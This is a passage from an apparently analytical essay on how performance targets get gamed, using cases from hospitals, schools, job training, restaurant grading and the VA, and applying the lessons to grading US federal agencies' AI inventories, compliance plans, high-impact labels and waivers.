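The measure was fairly close to what patients need. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes a study of five million English admissions between 2016 and 2018, in which death rates rose for patients who waited longer than five hours. There was about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours for a bed. Sicker patients may wait longer for other reasons, so the study can't prove that the delay caused the deaths, but its findings are consistent with Gruber's result.

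The early gains didn't last. The government lowered the target to 95% in 2010, and *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that hospitals as a whole had not met it since July 2015. More patients were arriving every year, and about 1.1 million waited over four hours in a typical year between 2011 and 2016. Hospitals faced penalties for much of that time, but these could not make up for the growing pressure on beds and staff.

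### Florida's school grades

In 1999 Florida began grading every public school from A to F, based mainly on state test scores. If a school got two Fs in four years, its pupils could use a state voucher to attend a private school. Scores at the worst schools rose the next year, and the state claimed that the voucher threat had worked.

Figlio and Rouse (2005), in *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, checked this with records of individual pupils in some of the state's districts. When they compared each school's average from year to year, they got results like the state's. On closer analysis, much of the improvement seemed to have other causes. The relative gain in reading was small, and changes in who attended the schools explained most of it.

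The study also used scores from a nationally standardised test that did not count towards the grade. Maths scores rose on both tests, which suggests that pupils had learned some maths and not just how to take the state test. But on the national test, the gains were mostly limited to pupils in the year group that the state graded. Schools had apparently concentrated on that year group, as the multitask model predicts. The improvement also seemed to come more from the shame of the low grade than from the vouchers, which gives some support to the idea that grades work through reputation.

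A change in the grading formula in 2002 gave researchers a better test, because some schools got an F that they might not have got under the old rules. In *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (2007), Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues compared pupils at these schools with pupils at schools with better grades. They also surveyed the state's public elementary schools three times over five years to find out what the schools had changed.

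Schools under pressure lengthened teaching time, concentrated on weaker pupils, reorganised the school day and gave teachers more resources. Pupils at F schools gained roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the first year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The gains were still visible three years later. Rouse and colleagues traced a significant portion of them to changes that schools reported in a survey. A good part remains unexplained and could come from changes the survey missed or from coaching for the test.

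*How Accountability Pressure on Failing Schools Affects Student Achievement* (Chiang, 2009) compared schools just below and just above the cut-off for an F. Gains in maths at the F schools largely persisted after pupils moved on to middle school, where their old teachers could no longer coach them, but gains in reading did not hold up as well.

Schools also gamed the tests by controlling who took them. Figlio (2006), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, found that Florida schools gave weak pupils longer suspensions than strong pupils for similar misconduct, and that the gap widened around the time of the tests. Suspended pupils missed the tests, so schools could keep low scores out of their averages without altering any answers.

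### Job training

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor and unemployed Americans through several hundred local agencies. States gave bonuses to agencies that met performance standards. One of the main standards was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme.

After a trainee's course ended, a job training agency could wait up to 90 days before recording an exit. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies timed exits much as one would expect from the bonus rules. They recorded the exit at once if the trainee had found work, and otherwise tended to wait in the hope that the trainee would find a job, recording a failure when the 90 days ran out.

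Agencies could also choose whether to record jobless trainees' exits in June, when the programme year ended, or hold them over into the next year. The timing affected bonuses but didn't help anyone find a job. Suppose an agency needed 60% of its leavers to have jobs to earn its bonus. If it had already reached 70%, it could record the exits of many jobless trainees in June, still earn the bonus and start July with fewer of them left to count. An agency far below 60% had the same reason to record them in June, since it would miss the bonus anyway. Only agencies near 60% had a reason to hold jobless trainees over.

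Courty and Marschke had unusually good data for testing whether the gaming did harm. In the late 1980s the Labor Department ran an experiment at 16 of these agencies that randomly offered about 20,000 applicants the programme or turned them away. The difference in earnings between the two groups shows what the training achieved, and an agency can't change that difference by moving a date. Courty and Marschke found that training helped people less where agencies were gaming the dates, so the gaming did harm. Agencies had presumably diverted staff time or cut some training short to suit the calendar. The 16 agencies had volunteered for the experiment, so they may not have been typical.

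Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the same experiment to test whether the short-term results that earned agencies bonuses went along with long-term gains for trainees. The relationship was weak and sometimes negative. A trainee who would have found a job without help counts as a success for the agency, although the programme did nothing for them. So an agency that recorded every exit honestly could still have earned a bonus without helping its trainees much.

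### Restaurant hygiene grades

In January 1998, after a television station filmed dirty kitchens with hidden cameras, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to post in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. County inspectors, not the restaurants, set the scores.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to favour cleaner restaurants. But inspectors could have raised the scores by marking more generously, since a restaurant owner is likely to argue much harder over an 89 once it means missing an A. Jin and Leslie therefore also looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which inspectors don't control. Admissions in Los Angeles fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years, this was the standard example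 of a simple public grade that made people safer.

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied restaurant inspection grades using more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grade gave diners hardly any information. New York's inspectors gave a wider range of grades, but a restaurant's score on one visit was almost no help in predicting its score on the next. New York's system also shifted inspectors from the most hazardous restaurants to settling disputes over grades.

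Ho's evidence doesn't rule out a benefit in Los Angeles, but a later paper by Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the 20% fall in admissions did not hold up. The researchers used more years of admissions data and added the illnesses that doctors must report to the state. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles began grading, so admissions there were bound to fall afterwards. When the researchers ran the analysis as if other southern counties had introduced grades in 1998, they found the same apparent effect, although none of those counties had changed its system.

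Anyone who starts grading after a scandal could make the same mistake. A neighbouring area is a useful comparison only if the same bad luck would have affected it, and northern California as a whole was a poor match for Los Angeles in those years.

Some evidence from New York is more favourable. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that salmonella infections in New York City fell about 5% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced letter grades in 2010. The study compared only one city with its surroundings, so it is open to the same objection as Jin and Leslie's. Restaurants may well have become cleaner in both cities, but I would not put much weight on any particular number.

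### Veterans' waiting times in Phoenix

The Department of Veterans Affairs wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days of the date they asked for. Waiting times counted in managers' appraisals, which affected their bonuses and pay. In spring 2014 a retired VA doctor alleged that patients in Phoenix had died while waiting on a secret list.

The VA's inspector general published its first findings that May. It had taken a random sample of 226 veterans who had their first primary care appointment in fiscal year 2013.

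| | Reported by the Phoenix hospital | Found by the inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first appointment | 24 days | 115 days |
| Share who waited more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

The investigators also found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official electronic list, so the hospital was not counting their waiting time. Healthcare Economist describes managers who believed that an off-the-books list was the only way to hit the target and save face.

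Staff could also make the wait look short for patients who did get an appointment. Schedulers were supposed to enter the date the patient wanted, and the computer counted the days from then. If the first free slot was three months away, a scheduler could offer it and, once the patient accepted, enter it as the desired date, which made the recorded wait zero. Some schedulers may have misunderstood the rules, but those who knew that the patient had wanted an earlier date were falsifying the record.

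In August the inspector general reported that investigators had reviewed the cases of more than 3,000 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. The investigators could not conclude that the delays had caused the deaths.

The problem extended beyond Phoenix. In June 2014 the VA published a national audit of its scheduling, in which about 13% of the schedulers interviewed said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the patient wanted. GAO had already reported in December 2012 that the VA's waiting times were unreliable, partly because schedulers recorded the desired date inconsistently. Congress and the VA could therefore have known, a year and a half before the scandal, that waiting times were too unreliable to judge anyone's performance by.

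### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Evidence of a better service | How people improved the number without it | Who recorded the data | Penalty for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English waiting lists | Shorter long waits and more admissions, relative to Scotland | Removed and suspended patients | The hospital | Managers could lose their jobs |
| English emergency departments | Shorter stays, and fewer deaths among affected patients | Placeholder admissions and adjusted times | The hospital | Dismissals, and later fines |
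| Florida schools | Changes in teaching, and maths gains that lasted | Suspended weak pupils around test time | The state, but schools influenced who took the test | Public shame and the threat of vouchers |
| Job training | None from the bonuses | Chose when to record exits | The training agency | No bonus |
| Restaurants | Disputed | Inspectors gave almost everyone an A in San Diego | Government inspectors | A worse card in the window |
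| Phoenix | None | False dates and unofficial lists | The hospital | Lower appraisals and bonuses |

Whether managers had an honest way to meet the target may explain these cases better than the severity of the penalty does. English managers risked their jobs and their hospitals improved, while Phoenix managers risked a smaller bonus and their hospital invented its figures. Campbell's law would lead one to expect the reverse. But English hospitals had growing budgets and several years' notice of each new limit, whereas the VA's own audit concluded that it had too few doctors to meet its 14-day target. An unattainable target doesn't always lead to false figures, though. When the English target became harder to meet after 2010, hospitals mostly missed it openly.

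How closely the measure followed the goal also mattered. Most patients benefit from a shorter time in an emergency department, even if staff achieve it to improve a statistic. Whether a trainee had a job on one particular day was a poor guide to whether training had helped, so agencies that focused on that measure did little for anyone. The VA's measure was close to its goal on paper, but it depended on a date that only the scheduler and the patient knew.

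English hospitals also kept their own records, so self-reporting doesn't always make a target useless. Independent inspection isn't enough either, since San Diego's inspectors did not work for the restaurants and still gave almost all of them the top grade. The most helpful check was a second source of evidence that nobody used to give out rewards, such as the treatment records in England, the national test in Florida or the job training experiment. The Los Angeles admissions data were also such a source, but they were misleading for a time because the comparison was wrong.

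FITARA is closer to the job training programme than to the English hospitals because of its mild penalties, self-reported data and loosely related measures. But a FITARA grade could also embarrass an agency in public, as an F embarrassed a Florida school.

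## Reviews of what federal agencies publish about their AI

As of December 2026, Congress, OMB and GAO do not appear to have given agencies letter grades for AI. The nearest thing to a proposal is Walkinshaw's wish for an AI category in a revived FITARA scorecard, which has no formula yet. But agencies must publish a good deal about their AI, and since 2022 researchers, auditors and campaigners have counted what the agencies published. A committee could turn any of those counts into a grade.

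### What agencies have to publish

The publishing requirements began with two executive orders from President Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 required certain agencies to publish plans for following OMB's guidance on regulating AI. Executive Order 13960 of December 2020 required agencies to list their own uses of AI, except for classified uses and research. For the first inventories, a council of agency CIOs asked for a summary of each use, a contact, the stage of development and whether the public could see the entry. Congress wrote the inventories into law in December 2022.

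OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a March memo usually cited as M-24-10, required every agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days and post a compliance plan within 180 days. An agency that didn't use AI and didn't expect to could post a statement saying so instead. By December 1, 2024, agencies also had to apply extra safeguards to AI uses that affected people's rights or safety, or stop those uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government’s Use of AI*.

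On April 3, 2025, the second Trump administration replaced that memo with OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21. The new memo kept the chief AI officers, inventories and compliance plans, but merged the two risk categories into one. An AI use is now high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact when they meet that test, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and deciding who gets a benefit or a loan.

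Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses:

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test the system in ways that reflect real use, and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, costs and likely effects, get a review from a colleague who did not help develop the system, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
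| Monitoring | Keep testing, and have people review the system periodically, where feasible |
| Training | Train operators on the particular system |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeals | Give affected people a timely human review, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

Four of the seven contain a phrase such as "where feasible", so a grader would have to decide whether an agency had a good reason for an omission. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, finds that the new memo no longer requires plain-language public notice or a right to opt out.

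Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they had put the practices in place. They must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. OMB can ask for the evidence in "accountability reviews", but the memo does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments or test results. Someone building a scorecard from public documents could therefore grade plans, strategies and inventories, but would have to rely on the agency's own account of its testing.

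An agency can also legitimately avoid some or all of the practices. An official can document that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify each waiver every year. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. Agencies must publish a summary of every such determination and waiver, or state that they have none.

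Dropping the high-impact label matters most for a scorecard because it can raise a score without any new testing, as in the earlier example of the ten relabelled uses. OMB warned that a use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, but it also acknowledged that AI can be part of a decision without being a principal basis for it. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026, however, the Office of Personnel Management said that AI tools supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can be right if a human specialist really makes the choice.

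### What reviewers found

Stanford researchers did the first broad count in 2022, looking for public evidence that agencies had carried out the two executive orders and a 2020 law on AI in government. A later Stanford paper, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 5 of the 40 agencies covered by the 2019 order had published the required plans. Langevin, citing what is apparently the same research, says that the researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the required actions and that nearly half of agencies had published no inventory despite evidence that they used machine learning.

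Some of the agencies without plans may not have known they needed one. GAO found that the White House science office had decided which agencies the 2019 order covered but had not told them. They included 14 of the 23 large civilian agencies in GAO's audit.

That audit, published in December 2023, compared the 23 agencies' first inventories with the CIOs' guidance. Twenty agencies had listed 1,241 uses, most of them still planned. Only five agencies gave complete information for every use. The stage of development was missing from 346 entries and was not one of the permitted answers in another 151. Nine agencies had included 277 research projects that they should have left out, and the State Department later removed 15 entries because they were not AI.

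Few of these errors look like gaming. Veterans Affairs entered "FDA approved" as a stage of development, explaining that none of the permitted answers fit and there was no "other" option. Listing research projects by mistake made agencies' use of AI look larger rather than smaller.

The five agencies with complete inventories were the Education and Justice departments, the National Science Foundation, the Office of Personnel Management and the Social Security Administration. Together they had listed 19 uses. Every agency that had listed more than six uses, including NASA with 390, had errors in its inventory. A grade for error-free inventories would therefore have rewarded agencies that had few uses or reported only a few of them. GAO's method could find faulty entries but not uses that agencies had left out.

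GAO asked 15 agencies to fix their inventories. In March 2024 the Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as evidence that it had done so, but GAO still found gaps.

Two groups then counted the compliance plans due in September 2024. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans* (Tobin-Miyaji, 2024), published by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), reports that only about half of agencies had complied on time. EPIC had found plans from 31 of 50 agencies by November. Wang and colleagues searched the websites of 266 agencies and bureaus and found 42 plans and 13 statements that an agency had no AI to cover.

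Tobin-Miyaji reviewed what the plans told the public about real systems and found most of the plans vague. The Energy Department's section on minimum practices mostly restated the requirement. The Securities and Exchange Commission said it would set up a group to identify barriers to using AI responsibly. The Veterans Affairs plan did not mention an app in the department's inventory that monitors veterans' phone use for signs of mental health problems.

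Wang and colleagues instead checked whether each plan addressed the points in OMB's template. The template wasn't public, so they reconstructed it from wording that appeared in several plans. They broke it into 58 questions and answered each one yes, partly or no. The fullest plans by this method included those of the General Services Administration, Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security. Tobin-Miyaji criticised all three. A plan can cover every heading and still tell veterans very little about an app they use, and readers had to consult dozens of pages of other policies to understand the General Services Administration and Homeland Security plans.

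The Stanford team also found chief AI officers at 80 of the 266 agencies, including 33 of the 35 largest. Of the 80 officers, 71 already held another senior post, such as CIO. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress to fund the officer's work requested an average of $270,000. In interviews, officers described tight deadlines and a heavy focus on compliance, which the researchers thought risked "compliance theater".

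An auditor with access to internal records can reach a different result from someone searching agency websites. In September 2024, GAO used evidence from the agencies to review 13 management and hiring requirements it had selected from President Biden's AI order, and rated all of them fully implemented. But these were specific tasks for a few central offices, and were probably easier to finish than duties that applied to every agency.

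### Turning the counts into grades

The government could get any grade from A to F for the same set of compliance plans. The letter grades below use the usual school scale, where an A starts at 90% and anything below 60% is an F.

| Agencies counted | Had posted a plan or statement | Share | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 largest, including late plans | 24 | 100% | A |
| The 24 largest, on time only | 19 | 79% | C |
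| The 24 largest and 11 other large agencies | 30 | 86% | B |
| 86 parent agencies | 55 | 64% | D |
| EPIC's 50 agencies | 31 | 62% | D |
| 266 agencies and bureaus, each counted separately | 55 | 21% | F |

The F is harsh because OMB had not said whether a bureau needed its own plan, and 173 smaller bodies relied on their parent department's. The A excludes small agencies. A committee could embarrass or protect the administration by choosing which agencies to count, without misreporting anything.

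Wang and colleagues contrast the 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published plans under the 2019 order. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, since the 86% covers only large agencies, but 64% would still be a large improvement. Agencies improved without letter grades. OMB gave them a template, a deadline and a standard web address, and a White House site listed many of the plans. The 2022 study may have helped by embarrassing agencies, but clear instructions are probably enough to get most of them to post a document.

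The other counts could become grades too:

| What reviewers counted | Possible grade | Result | How an agency could raise it without managing AI better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entries | Share with a permitted stage of development | 744 of 1,241 (60%) | List fewer uses |
| Chief AI officers | Share of large agencies that name one publicly | 33 of 35 (94%) | Give the CIO a second title |
| Budget requests | Share of the 24 largest that ask for money for the officer | 15 of 24 (63%) | Relabel existing IT spending |
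| Contents of plans | Share of the 58 questions that a plan answers | Different for each agency | Repeat the template's wording |

Giving the CIO a second title may be sensible. Officers told the Stanford team that small agencies might not have enough work for a full-time post. Marking down every shared post would push such agencies to hire someone they don't need.

Wang and colleagues did not give the plans overall marks. A committee that did so by counting each of the study's 58 questions equally would put little weight on safety. Only 16 questions concern the risks of the most sensitive uses, including five about how the agency handles waivers. Another seven are about recruiting people with AI skills. A plan that answered everything except the risk questions would score 72%, a C.

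### One agency's score

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, would have done well on most of these measures. It reported no AI uses for the first inventories, so GAO's 2023 audit found no errors and made it no recommendations. By October 2024, like the rest of the 24 largest agencies, it had named a chief AI officer and posted a compliance plan that referred to an AI governance body. It would score 100% on those four measures. Its only shortfall is that EPIC's list includes the plans of the other 23 agencies but not SBA's, perhaps because SBA's was hard to find.

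In September 2026, SBA's inspector general said the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

The score would correctly show that a named official was responsible for AI and that somebody had answered OMB's questions, but not whether the board in the plan ever met. SBA may have described a board it intended to create, or one that later lapsed. The board may also have fallen short of the 2025 rules, which call for a chair at about deputy secretary level. Dated minutes recording decisions on particular systems would help settle which of these happened. The score also would not show whether SBA had no AI in 2022, because an agency that overlooked its AI would have received the same clean result.

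Even a complete and honest plan can go out of date. The Agriculture Department's 2024 plan was among the most complete in the Stanford ranking. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 one of the department's IT officials called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. The remark may not have been about high-impact uses, for which human oversight is a minimum practice. But a score based on the plan would not have changed when the staff left.

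### Is it worth grading publication?

The best argument for grading agencies on what they publish is that outsiders can't question a system they have never heard of. Veterans Affairs had listed its phone app, which is the only reason Tobin-Miyaji could ask whether veterans had agreed to it. Inventories also let auditors draw a sample of systems to examine. The grade takes little work to produce and is hard to dispute, since a plan is either on the website or not.

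The main objection to reviewing what agencies publish is that it rewards them for being good at publishing. Langevin points out that well-funded agencies can build the necessary procedures while small ones struggle. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., said in its 2025 plan that it expected to issue no waivers, but it was still writing the procedure for issuing them. In a small agency like this, the same few people may write the plan and check the systems, and the multitask model predicts that paperwork will then displace the checking.

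I think it is worth grading agencies pass or fail on whether they publish a plan, but not from A to F on how thoroughly the plan covers the template. Passing takes fairly little work, and Congress can see which agencies to contact about missing plans. Letter grades would mostly encourage agencies to write longer plans.

Grading inventories takes more care, because an agency that lists every AI use will make more mistakes than one that lists almost none. A grader should penalise a missing use more heavily than a badly described one. To find missing uses, the grader would have to search contracts, privacy notices and inspectors general's reports.

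## Checks of agency AI reports against practice

The direct way for an agency to meet the April 3, 2026 deadline was to put the minimum practices in place for every high-impact use. An agency could also shorten its list of unfinished cases by deciding that a use was not high-impact, taking it out of service or waiving a practice. OMB allows all of these under certain conditions. Or the agency could post nothing, so that outsiders would not know what it had done.

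After the deadline, reporters contacted 28 agencies and read the inventories that some of them had updated. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives these results:

| Agency | What it reported in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
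| Labor | One high-impact use, which strips out personal information, with all the practices in place |
| NASA | One high-impact use; a spokesperson said it had proper guardrails, but the inventory listed monitoring as in progress and the independent review as incomplete |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information about appeals for the other two uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
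| Energy | Relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
| General Services Administration | Published an inventory without risk levels; said it had not had to stop any use |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, SBA | Listed no high-impact uses |
| Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Posted no update and did not answer the reporters |

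If a committee had graded agencies that month on the share of their deployed high-impact uses with every minimum practice in place, the EPA would have scored 0%, because it had one deployed high-impact use and disclosed that work on the practices was unfinished. Energy would have had no uses left to grade. If the committee counted that as a pass, it would have rewarded Energy for changing its labels and failed the EPA for disclosing that its work was late.

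Veterans Affairs had little to gain under such a formula from moving its four uses. Even if it had kept them in service with no safeguards, it would have scored 90 out of 94, or 96%, an A. But a filled-in field doesn't mean the practice is finished, because "in progress" also fills a field. NASA described one system one way in its inventory and another way when a reporter asked its spokesperson.

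### Relabelling

The Department of Energy's two uses were both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They were Copilot for Microsoft 365, which drafts text and summarises documents in office software, and Copilot Studio, which lets staff build their own assistants. The lab had probably been too cautious when it first labelled them, since a drafting assistant is rarely a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. But it may instead have been unable to complete the safeguards by April and found it quicker to change the label.

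Copilot Studio is harder to judge because staff could use it to build a tool that screens people. A list of what they had built by April would mostly settle whether the new label is right. If the list contains only meeting summaries, the label is right, whatever prompted the change. For the EPA's records system, an auditor would want to know whether anyone relies on it to decide, for example, which records to release or destroy.

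FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that HHS labeled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact and had demoted several systems that it previously thought could significantly affect the public. Veterans Affairs had 90 high-impact uses in service. Part of the gap must reflect real differences in the agencies' work, because Veterans Affairs runs a large hospital system while HHS mostly funds and regulates care. OMB also redefined the category in 2025, which could account for some of the demotions. An auditor could test this by applying the old and new definitions to each demoted system. The redefinition would not explain the demotion of any system that meets both.

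Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, posted an update about three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes changes in both directions. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had filled in before. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". Perhaps whoever edited the file simply blanked fields that no longer applied. The January version still has the old entries, so an auditor could ask whether CBP also stopped the monitoring they described.

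The department did explain why it downgraded a visa database that uses facial recognition to detect fraud, calling it an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. It also raised an airport screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact, which an agency that cared only about its score would not have done. Bowman thought the inventory had become more honest on that point. However, the department marked the appeal process for Answer Engine as not applicable, although Bowman thought the tool could lead to someone being kept off a flight or detained.

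Tools that suggest leads are the hardest to classify. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a Palantir system called ELITE to extract addresses from records such as rap sheets and warrants. Homeland Security presumed it was high-impact, then determined it was not. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agency said ELITE is not supposed to be a "primary basis for enforcement actions" because officers review the data and make the decisions. But OMB's test is whether the output is a principal basis for a decision, and a decision can have more than one. An officer can confirm that an address is correct and still have gone there only because ELITE produced it. Records of how many leads officers rejected, and why, would show how much their review changes.

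Some agencies should already have the documents an auditor would need. IRS policy requires the agency to centrally track findings that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and it lets a central official override them. A few overrides would be decent evidence of a real review, while none would mean either that staff classify uses well or that nobody checks their findings.

### Guidance on hiring tools

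The Office of Personnel Management's August 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explains how an agency can overcome the presumption that screening job applicants is a high-impact use. Under the memo, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own review justifies the decision.

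On this reasoning, OPM considers four kinds of use generally not high-impact:

- drafting job announcements and related documents
- helping officials evaluate applicants, including résumé screening and summaries
- checking case files before a final offer
- analysing hiring that has already finished

An official who relies on AI to screen résumés must review the applicant's whole file, not just the summary, and be able to reach the same result from the original documents. If officials just approve the AI's output, OPM considers the use high-impact "notwithstanding the nominal review step". The agency must also send its chief AI officer a written determination, for which OPM supplies model wording.

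An agency that follows this advice isn't gaming anything. Job advertisements shouldn't need an appeals process, and OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* describes agencies that were overly cautious while the average hire took 87 days. OPM has an interest in the outcome, since it wants to cut that average to 80 days and is adding AI features to the hiring software that agencies use. It says its advice does not change OMB's rules, and that OMB's memo prevails if the two conflict.

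Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) that clear instructions were generally a positive step. The advice on evaluating applicants struck him most, because an AI summary or recommendation will probably weigh heavily on whether a person gets the job, even if an official decides. He also said a number of agencies had used the same logic in their latest inventories.

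The exemption is in some tension with the wish for speed. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and a specialist needs ten minutes to read each application, about 67 hours in all. With AI summaries that point to the right pages, the specialist might need four minutes each and finish in 27 hours. A specialist who finishes in three hours has spent less than half a minute on each person and can't have read the files. These numbers are invented, but an auditor could get real ones from the hiring system's time stamps. The auditor could also have a second specialist judge a sample of the rejected applicants without seeing the AI output.

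The guidance will also make grades from different years hard to compare. ICE began using a résumé-screening tool in January 2026, listed it as high-impact, and had retired it by the July update. After August, an agency in ICE's position could keep such a tool and label it not high-impact, provided that officials actually read the applications. If many agencies do this, the number of high-impact uses will fall without any change in what the tools do. A committee could avoid this problem by counting presumed high-impact uses, which OPM's advice does not change, and showing separately how many each agency excluded.

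### Human reviewers after staff cuts

Both the exemption for hiring tools and the minimum practice of human oversight depend on officials having time to review the files. Will reports that Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop untenable, told a conference that AI agents would have to do the work "and then report back to us".

His conditions were that the agents have minimal privileges and run without a person only where an agency has a good risk framework, has analysed its networks and monitors them continuously. For an agent that sorts network alerts, this may be safer than relying on a tired analyst who approves everything. These conditions would not help a farmer whose loan application an AI system had wrongly marked as incomplete, because network monitoring can't detect that kind of error. An official from CBP at the same event supported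 keeping humans in the loop.

Staff cuts can make a label wrong even if no one changes the inventory. For example, an agency might decide that a screening tool is not high-impact because five specialists check its work, but have only one specialist a year later. OPM's model determination commits the agency to revisit the decision when the workflow changes materially. An inspector general could compare the dates of these determinations with staffing records for the same office. If the agency lost most of its reviewers and kept the old determination, it either missed the problem or chose to ignore it.

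### Retirement and return to pilot

OMB wants agencies to stop using tools they can't make safe, so retiring one is often the best result the rule could have. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that it had not helped in the way ICE intended, and pointed out that similar predictive models had caused controversy in other countries. A scorecard that penalised agencies for shrinking their AI inventories would discourage them from dropping tools like this.

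But an agency may list a tool as retired while staff still use it, or while a new tool does the same job under a different name. Login records and contract payments would show whether use had stopped. A replacement is harder to spot because, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, some agencies' entries have no unique identifier for tracking a tool from year to year.

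Moving a tool back to a pilot deserves more suspicion. ICE did this with a tool that captures and analyses licence plates, which had been operational since September 2025. It also removed every safeguard field, which had all read "in-progress". As a pilot, the tool could escape the minimum practices. Perhaps ICE restricted the tool to a trial in a few places until it could finish the safeguards, which would be a responsible choice. An auditor could check this by comparing the number of plate searches per week before and after the change, and could also ask for the chief AI officer's certification of the pilot.

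The inventory had already been wrong about deployment in other cases. ICE's live translation service, which staff use in immigration interviews, was listed as pre-deployment until July 2026 and then appeared with a start date of June 2025. A Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water was listed as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024. These errors may be clerical, but while they lasted, a grade covering only deployed uses would have left out both tools.

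### Waivers

Waivers are rare so far. FedScoop's April survey found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies using one. It waives the independent review of a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The lab labelled the tool as not high-impact, which would mean it needed no waiver. Having one anyway looks more like excessive caution than gaming.

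A waiver can be sensible, for instance when delaying a rescue tool for another review would endanger people. But an agency could also call ordinary inconvenience an "unacceptable impediment" to avoid a review it expects to go badly. Under OPM's model wording for a waiver, the agency names the controls that remain in place and states how long the waiver will last. An auditor could check whether those controls are running. Extensions were another formal route under the 2024 memo, and OMB approved short ones for five Homeland Security uses, according to FedScoop.

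An agency that wants less work gains more from determining that an AI use is not high-impact than from issuing a waiver. The determination lifts all seven practices at once, while a waiver lifts only the practices it names and needs yearly renewal. A low number of waivers could mean that agencies did the work or that they relabelled the difficult cases, so graders should count waivers and determinations together. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could indicate how well the safeguards are going in practice.

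### Silence and unlisted uses

An agency that posts no update may still have met its reporting requirements. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that OMB requires agencies to publish an inventory at least once a year and encourages more frequent updates, but FedScoop treated the April updates as required too. Homeland Security had also been operating at limited capacity for more than 50 days because of a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, since agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

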